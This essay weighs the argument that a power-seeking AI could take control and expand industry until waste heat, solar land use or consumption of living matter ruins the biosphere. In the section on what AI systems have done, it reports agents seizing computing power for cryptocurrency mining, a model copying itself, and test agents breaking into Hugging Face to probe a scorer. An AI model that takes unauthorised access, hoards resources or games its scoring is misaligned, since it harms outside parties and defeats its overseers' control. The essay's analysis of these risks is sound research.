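|---|---|
| Everything the other position offers, and something more | More likely than not, it chooses more power |
| Everything the other offers, with room to improve on it in every direction | It almost certainly chooses more power |
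| A copy of everything the other offers, with the outcomes relabelled, and something more | It is at least as likely to choose more power as less |
| A relabelled copy, with room to improve on it in every direction | More likely than not, it chooses more power |

The second row comes closest to the argument about resources. Suppose an AI would have a 60 per cent chance of achieving any given goal with a small power supply, and a 90 per cent chance with a large one. It would prefer the large supply whatever its goal was. Tarsney thinks that money, energy and computing power may work like this, although he admits that treating them as helpful for every possible goal requires considerable idealisation.

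Gallow objected that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology. Tarsney accepts that his first results are elementary, but points out that if more power is strictly better for an agent, the agent will accept at least a small sacrifice or risk to get it. The size of the risk it will accept depends on its goals.

Few real choices fit the table, because most options make some outcomes possible and rule out others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can predict what a random agent would choose in such cases. Imagine four possible outcomes and two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets one of the other three at random. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance for each of the others. An AI that is happy with everything except a single disaster is certain to get an outcome it likes in the first position,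 but has only a 5/6 chance in the second. An AI that wants only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it in the first position and a 1/2 chance in the second. Predicting which position a random agent would choose therefore requires knowing whether most agents are easy or hard to please.

The same uncertainty affects the argument about the biosphere. An easily pleased AI would mostly want protection against a few bad outcomes, which might require only a modest stock of machines, while a hard-to-please AI would have more reason to keep expanding.

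The prediction is better for an agent close to overwhelming power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No rational agent could do better by its own standards than to have it, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An AI with a good chance of getting such power would therefore be tempted to seek it, whatever its goals, unless it expected to do very well anyway or stood to lose a great deal by trying. Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict relatively little in a world of many strong rivals, where grabbing power is risky and rules out other good things.

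This matches the condition Bostrom put on his claim, which is that the superintelligence has no serious rivals. It also means the second premise of the argument isn't independent of the third, because an AI has the full incentive to acquire resources only if it is more or less free to take them. Present-day systems are far from that position, so if they didn't seek resources, that would be weak evidence about a later system that was free to take them.

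Tarsney leaves open how far one agent's power comes at the expense of another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any one of them could get whatever toppings they suggested, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at the same time. Power becomes rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way. One example would be a conflict over a field that can hold either wheat or solar panels, and there would be many such conflicts on a finite planet.

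### How much power is enough to be dangerous

Thorstad's central complaint is that the argument needs a much stronger claim than its defenders usually support. It needs many intelligent agents to pursue resources and power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It is stronger than the claim that resources and power would help with many goals, and stronger than the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue them. He has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people try to rule the world, and he doesn't think that this is only because they expect to fail.

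Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it may care at least modestly about their people. AIs might likewise want power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction.

In both examples, the restraint comes from caring about others, so they don't show that an AI indifferent to people would hold back. Thorstad can answer that somebody then has to show that such AIs will exist. Showing that AIs will be misaligned is not enough, because an AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The AI in the argument must either give far too little weight to human disempowerment or value something else so highly that it outweighs everything people stand to lose.

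In Stuart Russell's well-known example, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives tumours to every living person so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. It refused at once and gave the right moral reasons. He concludes that an AI able to understand language would not need its goals stated as crude instructions, and so would be much less prone to this kind of disaster.

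GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that a model can recognise a monstrous plan, but weaker evidence of what a model would do over thousands of steps with real tools and a score to improve, when nobody has asked it about morality. If Bostrom is right about intelligence and goals, an AI could also fully understand what people want and give it no weight.

Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments don't establish the strong thesis, and he seems to be right about the theorems. No theorem shows that most goals, or even most goals that training is likely to produce, would lead an AI to take so much that people couldn't survive. Even without a proof, the risk could be high enough to worry about. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be more than enough.

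### Intelligence without ambition

The machine learning researcher Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker argue that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human ambition onto machines. In their view, people want to dominate one another because of how humans evolved, and a machine with a different origin could be highly intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this case in a 2019 essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*.

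The objection works against stories in which a machine becomes clever and therefore wants to rule, but not against the argument about resources, which doesn't depend on a wish to dominate. Turner and colleagues cite both men and reply that the tendency in their theorems comes from the structure of the choices. The agent at the junction has no instincts, and it still goes right three times in four. In the same way, a company can buy the last farmland in a valley for a car park without wanting to humble the farmers.

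People often pile up land and money far beyond any use they have for them, but LeCun and Pinker are right that an AI need not share this craving. An AI without it would take resources only when they served its goal well enough to justify the trouble, so AIs with modest tasks look safer than a comparison with human conquerors would suggest. However, today's language models may pick up some of the craving even though evolution didn't shape them, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, in which ambition is a favourite theme.

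### What AI systems have done

Some of the clearest examples come from small experiments that Thorstad describes. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. In surroundings with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The agent had come to pursue keys for their own sake, though they were useful only for opening chests. Another agent, trained where trees were abundant, learned to chop them down as fast as it could. When researchers moved it to new surroundings, it cut down the forest.

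Both agents repeated habits that had worked in training, without reasoning that more resources would help with a further goal. This is true even of the tree-cutter, which resembles the AI in the argument. Thorstad adds that both systems were very simple, and he expects training on a broad range of situations to make such errors rarer.

Other experiments suggest that the pull toward resources may be weaker. One agent earned rewards when it saw few dry tomatoes. It put a bucket over its head so that it could see none, and stopped watering. It could now succeed without water, so it had no reason to compete with its neighbours for water. When an AI can get a high score with a simple trick, it may have less reason to gather resources than its designers expected.

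In 2025, He and colleagues published InstrumentalEval, a set of tasks that test language models for instrumental goals. They used it to compare models trained mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a system gets rewards for results, with models trained mainly on people's ratings of their answers. The researchers suspected that the emphasis on results would make instrumental goals more common. In some of their early experiments, a model with the task of making money turned to copying itself. A model doesn't have to value its own survival to do this, since more copies could earn more money. Such tests show that a model can find the steps that Omohundro predicted. They are less informative about how often it would take them unprompted, because a written scenario can suggest the behaviour that the testers are looking for.

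A reported case from the Chinese company Alibaba is closer to what the argument predicts. An AI agent is said to have diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining during training, which looks very much like pursuit of a convergent instrumental goal. If the agent was going to spend the proceeds on its task, the mining was instrumental. If it was imitating something from its training data, or stumbled on mining while trying out its tools, the case shows poor control of the agent but no pull toward resources.

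The motive is somewhat clearer in an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

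The agents took access that nobody had given them because it helped them pursue another goal. This instrumental behaviour harmed an outside company. It also weakens the reassurance Thorstad draws from GPT-4o's sensible answer, because systems that can explain why a break-in is wrong may still commit one to pursue a score. But the agents' purpose appears to have been narrow, and METR's finding gives no reason to think they were trying to get as many computers as they could.

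An agent that takes computing power for a task has a reason to stop when the task is done, or earlier if more computing power no longer helps. An agent with an open-ended drive to acquire computing power has no such stopping point. Testers can't tell the two apart from a single theft, since both would begin in the same way. They could learn more by giving an agent far more than its task requires and watching whether it keeps collecting, whether it continues after the task is finished, and how much of its score it would give up to get more. The key-collecting agent would probably fail this test. The agents in the Hugging Face incident might well pass it, but they would still be dangerous to anyone who kept them from raising their score.

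An open-ended goal can arise by accident in training, but a company also gives its agents one when it tells them to keep raising profits year after year.

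## How fast automated industry could grow

The fourth premise of the argument is that an AI's industry can grow to planetary scale. Today's machines are far from that size. The world's data centres, including those that don't run AI, used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts, less than a third of 1 per cent of the roughly 20 terawatts of energy people use in all. If data centres stayed at that size, even a completely indifferent AI running in them would pose little threat to the biosphere by using up resources.

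Data centres' power use would have to double between eight and nine times to grow from 55 gigawatts to 20 terawatts, which is humanity's present energy use. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, which means doubling about every five years. At that pace they would reach 20 terawatts around 2070. If they doubled every year instead, they would reach it in about 2034. After thirteen more doublings, they would use as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight, although heat and the loss of land would cause damage well before then.

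Data centres can't grow like this without power stations, chip factories and mines, which all need machines made in other factories. How fast an AI's industry could grow therefore depends on how quickly the whole system could build a copy of itself.

### From supervised workers to factories that copy themselves

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages of growth. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the piece and labels it a rough research note.

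In the first stage, AIs do the thinking and people do the manual work. Workers wear cameras and microphones so that an AI can watch them and give moment-to-moment advice, and AIs also plan whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a factor of 2 for bringing ordinary workers closer to the best, 3 for running every firm as well as the top ones, and 2 for office workers who move into manual jobs after AIs take over their old ones, then round the result down from 12 to 10. This looks generous, because the top firms presumably have better workers and machines as well as better managers, so the first two factors overlap.

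Once people can't work any more efficiently, robots take over the manual work too. A network of factories makes parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and the network as a whole can build another like it, so no single robot has to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI labour, the number of robots and other machines would at first double in about a year.

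They reach this figure in two ways. One starts from existing factories. In 2022, American manufacturers had about $5.4 trillion of physical capital and used it to produce $2.6 trillion of value. If all that value went into new factories, their capital would double in about two years. Human labour makes up roughly half the cost of production, but they expect the gain from running day and night to outweigh that cost. Better management by AIs might then cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

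The other estimate starts from how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that works day and night at twice an average worker's pace would do about $240,000 of work a year at American manual wages. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would mean building new factories in weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years. They then halve it, because AIs would replace the engineers and managers whose pay may make up half the price of a robot.

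Both calculations rest on adjustments that could easily be off by a factor of two. The main text gives an initial doubling time of about a year, but the appendix on initial doubling times ends with "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

A constant doubling time also assumes that robots never get cheaper to make. Using data from other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, as it would if robots followed the economy as a whole, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. After a little over five years, there would be 512 times as many robots.

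The data come from industries that mostly grew far more slowly than this, so nobody knows whether the pattern would hold. Davidson and Hadshar extend it to the point where robots use 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and in their most aggressive case the doubling time falls below one second, which is absurd. That 5 per cent is about 10,000 terawatts, or 500 times what humanity uses now. They call this the Earth's carrying capacity for robots, but the calculation doesn't account for other life on Earth.

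The third stage is manufacture at very small scale, perhaps atom by atom. Small things are faster to build, and some bacteria double in hours. Davidson and Hadshar think animals with brains are a better guide to machines that must do complicated work. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they suggest that robots might at best double in days or weeks. A reader of *The industrial explosion* on the forum LessWrong objected that this was too slow and doubted that evolution had found the fastest design. But fruit flies multiply on ready-made food, which industry lacks, and nobody has shown that anything can turn ore and sunlight into a working excavator at that speed. The argument about the biosphere doesn't depend on this stage, since doubling every year for ten years would already multiply industry about a thousandfold.

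### An economy with free labour

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of articles by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, depends less on guesses about robots. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity and ore used to make each dollar's worth of metal. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and machines and how fast they wear out. Binder assumes that machines do all the work, that production methods otherwise stay the same, and that the economy reinvests everything it makes.

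The idea is easiest to see with a single industry. Suppose $100 of machines turn out $120 of goods a year. Of these, $40 go into materials and $10 replace worn-out equipment. That leaves $70 for new machines, so the stock grows at a rate of 0.7 a year and, compounding continuously, doubles in about a year. With many industries the balance becomes:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *x* lists the output of every industry. For each dollar of output, *A* gives the materials an industry uses up, *D* the equipment it must replace, and *K* the buildings and machines it needs to have. Binder looks for the mix of industries that allows the highest growth rate, *g*, using mathematics that John von Neumann worked out in the 1930s.

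With free labour and today's working hours, *g* is 0.61 a year, a doubling time of 1.1 years. Binder then lets factories run longer and adds costs and delays one at a time. Each row includes the costs from the rows above it.

| What the estimate includes | Doubling time if plants run day and night, with normal stops | Doubling time if plants never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
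| The cost of robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output going to consumption | 26 months | 15 months |

Robots have little effect on the result because Binder assumes they are cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. He also assumes that one server could replace more than a hundred workers, based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. In a later summary, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. His own series shows a larger effect, with the doubling time at today's working hours rising from 1.2 to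 2.1 years. Commenting as djbinder, he accepts that a thousandfold rise in computing costs could greatly slow growth, but he expects such costs to fall quickly.

The economy in the table also differs greatly from today's. Construction would rise from 5 per cent of output to about 20 per cent, and machinery from 1 per cent to 17 per cent. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of what they reinvest replaces things that have worn out, because there would be no workers for extra factories. The transition would take time, and Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation and another two years to double again.

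Better-directed human workers would waste less, but they could hardly make ten times as many goods with two or three times the electricity. That makes it hard to believe in the tenfold rise from better direction that the summary of *The industrial explosion* predicts "within a few years".

Binder regards his one-year figure as conservative because it assumes production methods designed around expensive human labour. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he removes offices and other things that only human staff need, makes equipment cheaper and less durable, and brings back older methods. A 1947 steel mill, for example, employed more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per ton of steel, which would be preferable if labour cost almost nothing. He estimates that such changes would reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months, though he is more confident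 about the saving on offices than about most of the other gains.

### Ores, oil and permits

Fast growth would use up the best deposits first. Copper ore was about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and is about 0.5 per cent now. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times the present size, miners would be working ore with about 0.15 per cent. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, copper no longer forms separate grains but is dispersed through ordinary rock, and extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium, which makes up about 8 per cent of the Earth's crust, could replace copper in most electrical uses. Mining is also such a small part of output that scarcer metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

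These estimates stop at ten times the present economy, where Binder says the extrapolation for copper probably breaks down. The argument about the biosphere may depend on industry growing a hundredfold or more. Iron and aluminium are plentiful enough that neither sets an obvious limit, but an economy that large would have to use a different mix of materials, and its growth rate can't be estimated from Binder's tables. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that extracting gold and silver from common rock at today's rate would cost more than the whole economy produces. People would use less of both metals as prices rose, but electronics require some gold.

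Oil would run short much sooner, because building the machinery for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. There is plenty of coal, but Binder assumes that people would switch to other energy because burning so much coal would be catastrophic for the climate. Without counting delays, an electrified economy would double in about 18 months with solar panels and batteries, or 17 months with nuclear power. Both are slower than the corresponding row of the table, which assumes that giving up fossil fuels slows growth less. The solar figure also assumes only four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed that this was not enough after a reader objected.

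An AI that gave no weight to living things might burn the coal. Industry would then grow faster, and the damage would start earlier.

Delays matter more as growth speeds up. Suppose machines could reproduce at a rate *b* if each new one started work at once, but it takes *T* years before a new machine is running. The actual growth rate *g* then satisfies:

*g* = *b* × e^(−*gT*)

With *b* at 0.8 and no delay, the economy doubles in about ten months. A one-year delay lengthens this to 17 months. If engineers then made the machines twice as productive, the doubling time would fall only to 11 months, compared with five months without the delay. Even a superintelligence could not eliminate all delays through better designs, because some steps in construction, such as the hardening of concrete, take time.

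According to Forethought's notes for its podcast with Binder, annual doubling holds even under "heavy regulation". The published calculations don't model regulation directly. The closest case assumes that new structures take an average of two years to become useful, which gives a doubling time of about 17 months. The faster estimates in the third part of the series assume that AI eliminates regulatory delays.

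Long waits for permits may slow growth less than Binder's two-year construction delay does, because little equipment stands idle while an application is pending and a company that expects to grow can apply early. A cap on the number of permits, or on total energy use, is much harder to get around. The calculations can't show whether governments would impose one.

### The case for slower growth

The current AI boom is a small test of how quickly investment can be turned into industrial capacity. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by another 75 per cent in 2026. But it has kept its 2030 forecast for data centres close to the one it made a year earlier, because suppliers can't keep up. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) shows years-long waits for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission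 lines. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, will probably last until at least the end of 2027. Communities are also opposing data centres near their homes.

Binder leaves such order backlogs out of his calculations because, he argues, they reflect the length of the queue rather than the time it takes to build a turbine. This is reasonable for an economy that has already expanded its turbine factories, but it is a poor guide to the first few years, when robot makers would be waiting for the same transformers as everyone else. The bottlenecks are therefore stronger evidence for a slow start than for slow growth afterwards.

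Chips may be a more persistent problem. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that the most advanced chip factories are so complex and slow to build that they might limit growth after a few doublings, even if they didn't at first. djbinder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that an economy could make up for long waits by building more capacity. He added that he hadn't looked into it in detail and might be missing a bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry. The objection remains open until someone investigates it, because a small industry can hold up a large one if nothing can replace its product.

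All these estimates begin after machines have learned to do physical work, a stage the economist Chad Jones thinks could be some way off. In a June interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that AI could help design better robots but that this might take a decade of repeated attempts. He also said that if AIs and robots could eventually do every human task, the usual growth models would predict explosive growth. He therefore disagrees with Binder more about when full automation will arrive than about what would follow.

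In a very preliminary paper, Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which machines improve quickly but people still do some essential tasks, so the slow tasks hold back the rest. Growth accelerates, but output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. They acknowledge that the weakest part is their use of ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation proceeds.

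Binder replies that a few human tasks would not hold back growth for long. If people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. He expects that machines would have learned the last task by then. This calculation works only if displaced workers can do the remaining task, so it would fail if that task were, say, repairing chip-making equipment, which few people know how to do.

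The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of transformation and, in July 2026, found no decisive evidence that an industrial explosion had begun. Full automation is still to come, though, so this is little evidence of what would happen after it. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, remarked that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, because Binder calculates the fastest growth that current methods allow, and an economy could grow more slowly simply because nobody wanted that many machines.

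Another reader raised this point by asking who would buy a car every other day. People's wants might well limit growth if people stayed in control, but if an AI with an open-ended goal were in control, its factories could supply its own projects without human customers. How fast industry would grow therefore also depends on AIs' goals, the subject of the argument's second premise.

### Whether competition rules out restraint

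People could decide not to allow such growth, but Binder thinks they would find this very hard. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up, China could soon have a far larger industrial base, and if both refused, they would have to stop every other country as well. He also expects competition to keep reinvestment high. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output of the second after two years. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in such a race.

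The incentive is real, but restraint could still work even if, as Binder concludes, "Someone would say yes." If a small country with 1 per cent of the world's industry said yes and doubled its industry every year, it would need nearly seven years to match the world's present output, plus the years needed to build its first automated factories. It would also have to import chips and electrical equipment, some of which only a few producers make. Such bottlenecks would slow its growth, and the large powers could use them to control it if they agreed to do so.

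An agreement to limit industrial growth would be easier to check than one about software. The IEA already tracks the construction of AI data centres by satellite, and nobody could hide enough mines and power stations to threaten the biosphere. Nuclear weapons are a mildly encouraging precedent because only nine countries have them, although many more could have built them. But countries that limited growth would give up a chance to become several times richer, a far greater economic sacrifice than giving up nuclear weapons, and they would have to maintain the limits for as long as the technology existed.

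Restraint is therefore hardest in a race between the largest powers, where each fears that the other will cheat, and this is where Binder's argument is strongest. If both sides' output were doubling every year, a two-year head start would give one side four times the output of the other, so neither could safely wait for clear proof that the other had broken an agreement.

Even then, competition gives governments a reason to build quickly but not to destroy their own food supply. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them fed. Binder warns that full automation would remove this need, as oil wealth already has for some rulers. The rulers would still need a small area of farmland to feed themselves, but if AIs made the decisions, they would need no farmland at all.

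## How industry on that scale could make the Earth uninhabitable

Machines could make the Earth unlivable without attacking anyone, because a large enough industry would heat the surface, cover the ground and change the air simply by running. This is the physical half of the argument's fifth premise, and fairly simple arithmetic is enough to test it. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts of power, and we can count how many times that figure would have to double before each kind of damage set in. If industry doubled every year, the number of doublings would also be the number of years.

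### The Earth's heat balance

Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. A motor warms its bearings, and the light from a lamp warms the wall it falls on. The Earth can get rid of this waste heat only by radiating it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write the balance as:

*S*/4 × (1 − *A*) + *Q* = *τσT*⁴

The left side is the energy that warms the surface. *S* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, about 1,360 watts per square metre, and dividing it by 4 averages it over the whole globe, including the night side. *A* is the share the Earth reflects, about 0.3, and *Q* is waste heat per square metre. The right side is the energy that escapes. *T* is the surface temperature in kelvins, *σ* is a physical constant, and *τ*, about 0.6, accounts for greenhouse gases trapping some of the heat.

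Without waste heat, the left side is about 238 watts per square metre, or 121,000 terawatts for the whole Earth. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, a slightly warmer Earth radiates a good deal more heat. If waste heat reached 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, the average surface temperature would rise by only a quarter of 1 per cent, from 288 kelvins (15°C) to about 288.7.

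That 1 per cent is about 1,200 terawatts, or 2.4 watts per square metre. It is 60 times what humanity uses now, and industry would reach it after six doublings. Today's waste heat is 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. Doubling carbon dioxide adds a little under 4 watts, which waste heat would match between its sixth and seventh doublings.

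The estimate of 0.7 degrees is probably too low, because warming causes further warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. The formula gives about 1.2 degrees for a doubling of carbon dioxide, but climate scientists expect about 3. Increasing the 0.7-degree estimate by the same proportion gives nearly 2 degrees of warming from 2.4 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam accept that their formula leaves out these effects and so underestimates the warming.

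At 6 degrees of warming, models in which species depend on one another suggest that biodiversity could collapse worldwide. At around 12 degrees, heat stress could make large regions uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. At 42 degrees, when the surface would average 57°C, the Earth might start to lose its oceans. By the formula alone, waste heat causes 6 degrees of warming at about 10,000 terawatts, nine doublings from now, and 42 degrees at about 88,000 terawatts, after twelve doublings. With the further warming included, 6 degrees might come after seven or eight doublings.

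If industry doubled every year, the oceans would delay the warming by only a few years. Heating their top 100 metres by one degree takes about four years of waste heat at the 1 per cent level, and by the end of those four years the industry would be giving off 16 times as much heat.

### Which power sources add heat

The amount a terawatt of power warms the Earth depends on its source. Coal, uranium and fusion fuel all add heat, because using them releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. A typical nuclear power station releases about three watts of heat for every watt of electricity it delivers, including the heat the electricity eventually becomes. Power beamed down from orbit also adds heat, because it brings in sunlight that would have missed the Earth.

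A solar panel on the ground collects sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, so it adds heat only if it is darker than the ground it covers. According to Balbi and Lingam, perfectly black panels on a planet that reflects 30 per cent of its sunlight would add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they collected. They point out that this is a lower bound, because it assumes the panels turn all the light they absorb into useful power.

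Solar panels turn about a fifth of the sunlight that falls on them into electricity. If a panel that reflects 10 of every 100 watts of sunlight replaces farmland that reflects 20, it delivers 20 watts of electricity and adds 10 watts of heat. In a bright desert that reflects 35 watts, the same panel adds 25 watts of heat, more than the electricity it delivers. Solar panels on the ground therefore add much less heat than nuclear power, but in a desert they may be no better than beamed power.

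Fuel wouldn't run out soon enough to prevent the warming. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate how much energy fusion could release from the deuterium in seawater. By their estimate, fusion could release energy as fast as the Earth absorbs it from sunlight, and keep doing so for about four million years. Greater efficiency wouldn't help much either. If machines somehow gave off a tenth as much heat for the same power, growth would cancel the gain after little more than three doublings of industry's power use.

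### Decades or centuries

Energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1800. Balbi and Lingam calculate that a civilisation whose energy use grew by even 1 per cent a year would make its planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of its growth. If humanity's energy use grew at that rate from its present 20 terawatts, the Earth would warm by 6 degrees in about 630 years.

Nachtrieb, of MIT's business school, and Smith, of the rocket company Blue Origin, get a much shorter time. They calculate that at 15 per cent growth a year, which they describe as the current rate for AI infrastructure, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years.

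The smaller of the calculation's two problems is its starting temperature, which isn't given. The result fits a start at 255 kelvins, the temperature the Earth would have if it absorbed the same sunlight but had no greenhouse gases. Starting from the real surface average of 288 kelvins leaves less room for warming and shortens the time to 62 years.

The other, more serious problem is that the calculation applies the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, 15 per cent, to all the energy that people use, including the fuel in cars and furnaces. AI accounted for only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity use in 2024. If only AI's electricity use grew at 15 per cent and everything else grew at 2 per cent, boiling would take about a century. Nachtrieb and Smith separate the two in a computer simulation later in the paper, so the mistake mainly affects their headline figure.

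*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper, points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before it boiled. If only AI's electricity use grew, at 15 per cent a year, it would double every four or five years, and the formula gives 6 degrees of warming after about 80 years. If it doubled every year instead, as in the estimates for fully automated industry, it would take between 17 and 18 years to reach the same warming, starting from today's data centres.

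### Land under panels

An industry that relied on solar power would run short of land. In a reasonably sunny place, a field packed with panels delivers about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Half a million square kilometres of such fields, about the area of Spain, could supply all the energy humanity uses today. Supplying 1,000 terawatts would take 25 million square kilometres, which is a sixth of all land and more than the world's cropland, which covers about 16 million.

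Industry would need an area equal to all cropland after five doublings and an area equal to all land, including Antarctica, after eight. Davidson and Hadshar call 10,000 terawatts the Earth's carrying capacity for robots. Generating that much power would take about 250 million square kilometres of today's solar panels, and at least 100 million square kilometres of them would have to float on the sea. If panels became three times as efficient, industry would reach each of these areas between one and two doublings later.

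The first solar panels could go in the Sahara rather than on farmland. The Sahara could supply about 360 terawatts, 18 times what humanity uses now. But once energy demand reached that level, one more doubling would require panels elsewhere, and industry also needs room for mines, factories and roads.

Solar panels collect far more energy than the plants they replace. According to Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), net primary production, the plant matter that photosynthesis adds in a year after the plants' own respiration, averages 0.43 kilograms of carbon per square metre of land, or about half a watt. The panels' 40 watts are about 80 times as much. Freitas quotes an early warning from K. Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of molecular nanotechnology. Drexler wrote that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could outcompete real ones and fill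 the biosphere with foliage that nothing can eat.

### Living things as fuel

An AI could also burn the living matter itself. Soares and Benson-Tilsen estimated that a square metre of land carries about ten days' worth of sunlight in chemical energy. Soares later repeats the claim in *but why would the ai kill us*, but says he is quoting the figure from memory and hasn't done the calculation for years.

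BioNumbers, a biology database, gives the total from Bar-On, Phillips and Milo's 2018 census of all kingdoms of life, *The biomass distribution on Earth*, as about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Dry plant matter weighs about twice as much as the carbon in it, the conversion that *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes* uses. If each kilogram of dry matter yields 19 megajoules, as wood does, all living things together hold about 2 × 10²² joules, roughly the energy the Earth absorbs from sunlight in two days.

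Soares's figure is still about right for land. Nearly all living matter is on land, which covers only three-tenths of the Earth, and not all the sunlight the Earth absorbs reaches the ground. The living matter on an average square metre of land holds about as much energy as the sunlight that falls there in eight days.

Living matter would be a more attractive fuel for a small industry than for a large one. All of it would last 33 years at humanity's present rate of energy use but only eight months at 1,000 terawatts. A young industry might therefore burn forests, though the world's coal holds nearly 28 times as much energy as everything alive. Human bodies would add very little, since all of them together probably hold less energy than the Earth absorbs from the Sun in a minute.

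Soares argues that even a small gain would speed up an AI's expansion and let it reach more galaxies before they move out of range. The AI would still gain far more from the land.

### Machines that eat the biosphere

Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, examined a more extreme possibility, in which microscopic robots build copies of themselves out of living things. He calls this "ecophagy", better known as "grey goo". Such robots might consist mainly of carbon, which makes up about 23 per cent of living matter by weight but only 0.03 per cent of the Earth's crust. Living things would also supply them with energy. Ordinary rock would be a very poor fuel, because its natural radioactivity yields less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while current designs for such robots need at least 100,000.

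Freitas supposes that a robot of about 70 million atoms can copy itself in roughly 100 seconds. Leaving heat aside, he finds that a population starting from a single robot could use up all the carbon in living things in about two hours. The wind would take a month to carry robots around the world from one place, but robots released at a million evenly spaced sites would need only 40 minutes.

Heat is a tighter limit. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of robots gives off about 100 megajoules, roughly five times as much as burning a kilogram of wood. To keep the Earth from warming by more than about 4 degrees, the robots would have to take about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Even if they heated the surface to the boiling point of water, their last doubling alone would take about 12 days.

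These limits might not save anyone. Freitas chose 4 degrees because he thought people would notice that much warming and fight back, but an AI that had already overpowered them would have no need to hide. McCluskey objected in a mailing-list discussion that robots could spread faster than Freitas calculated, because they could release some of their heat without being slowed down. Drexler thinks building a kilogram of material might in theory give off only 0.1 megajoules of heat, which would make the process a thousand times faster, though Freitas knew of no design that could do this.

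The greater doubt is whether anyone, or any AI, could build such a robot. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to copy themselves and can digest only certain kinds of food. Freitas thought that robots able to eat everything would require a long, deliberate effort and were highly unlikely to arise by accident.

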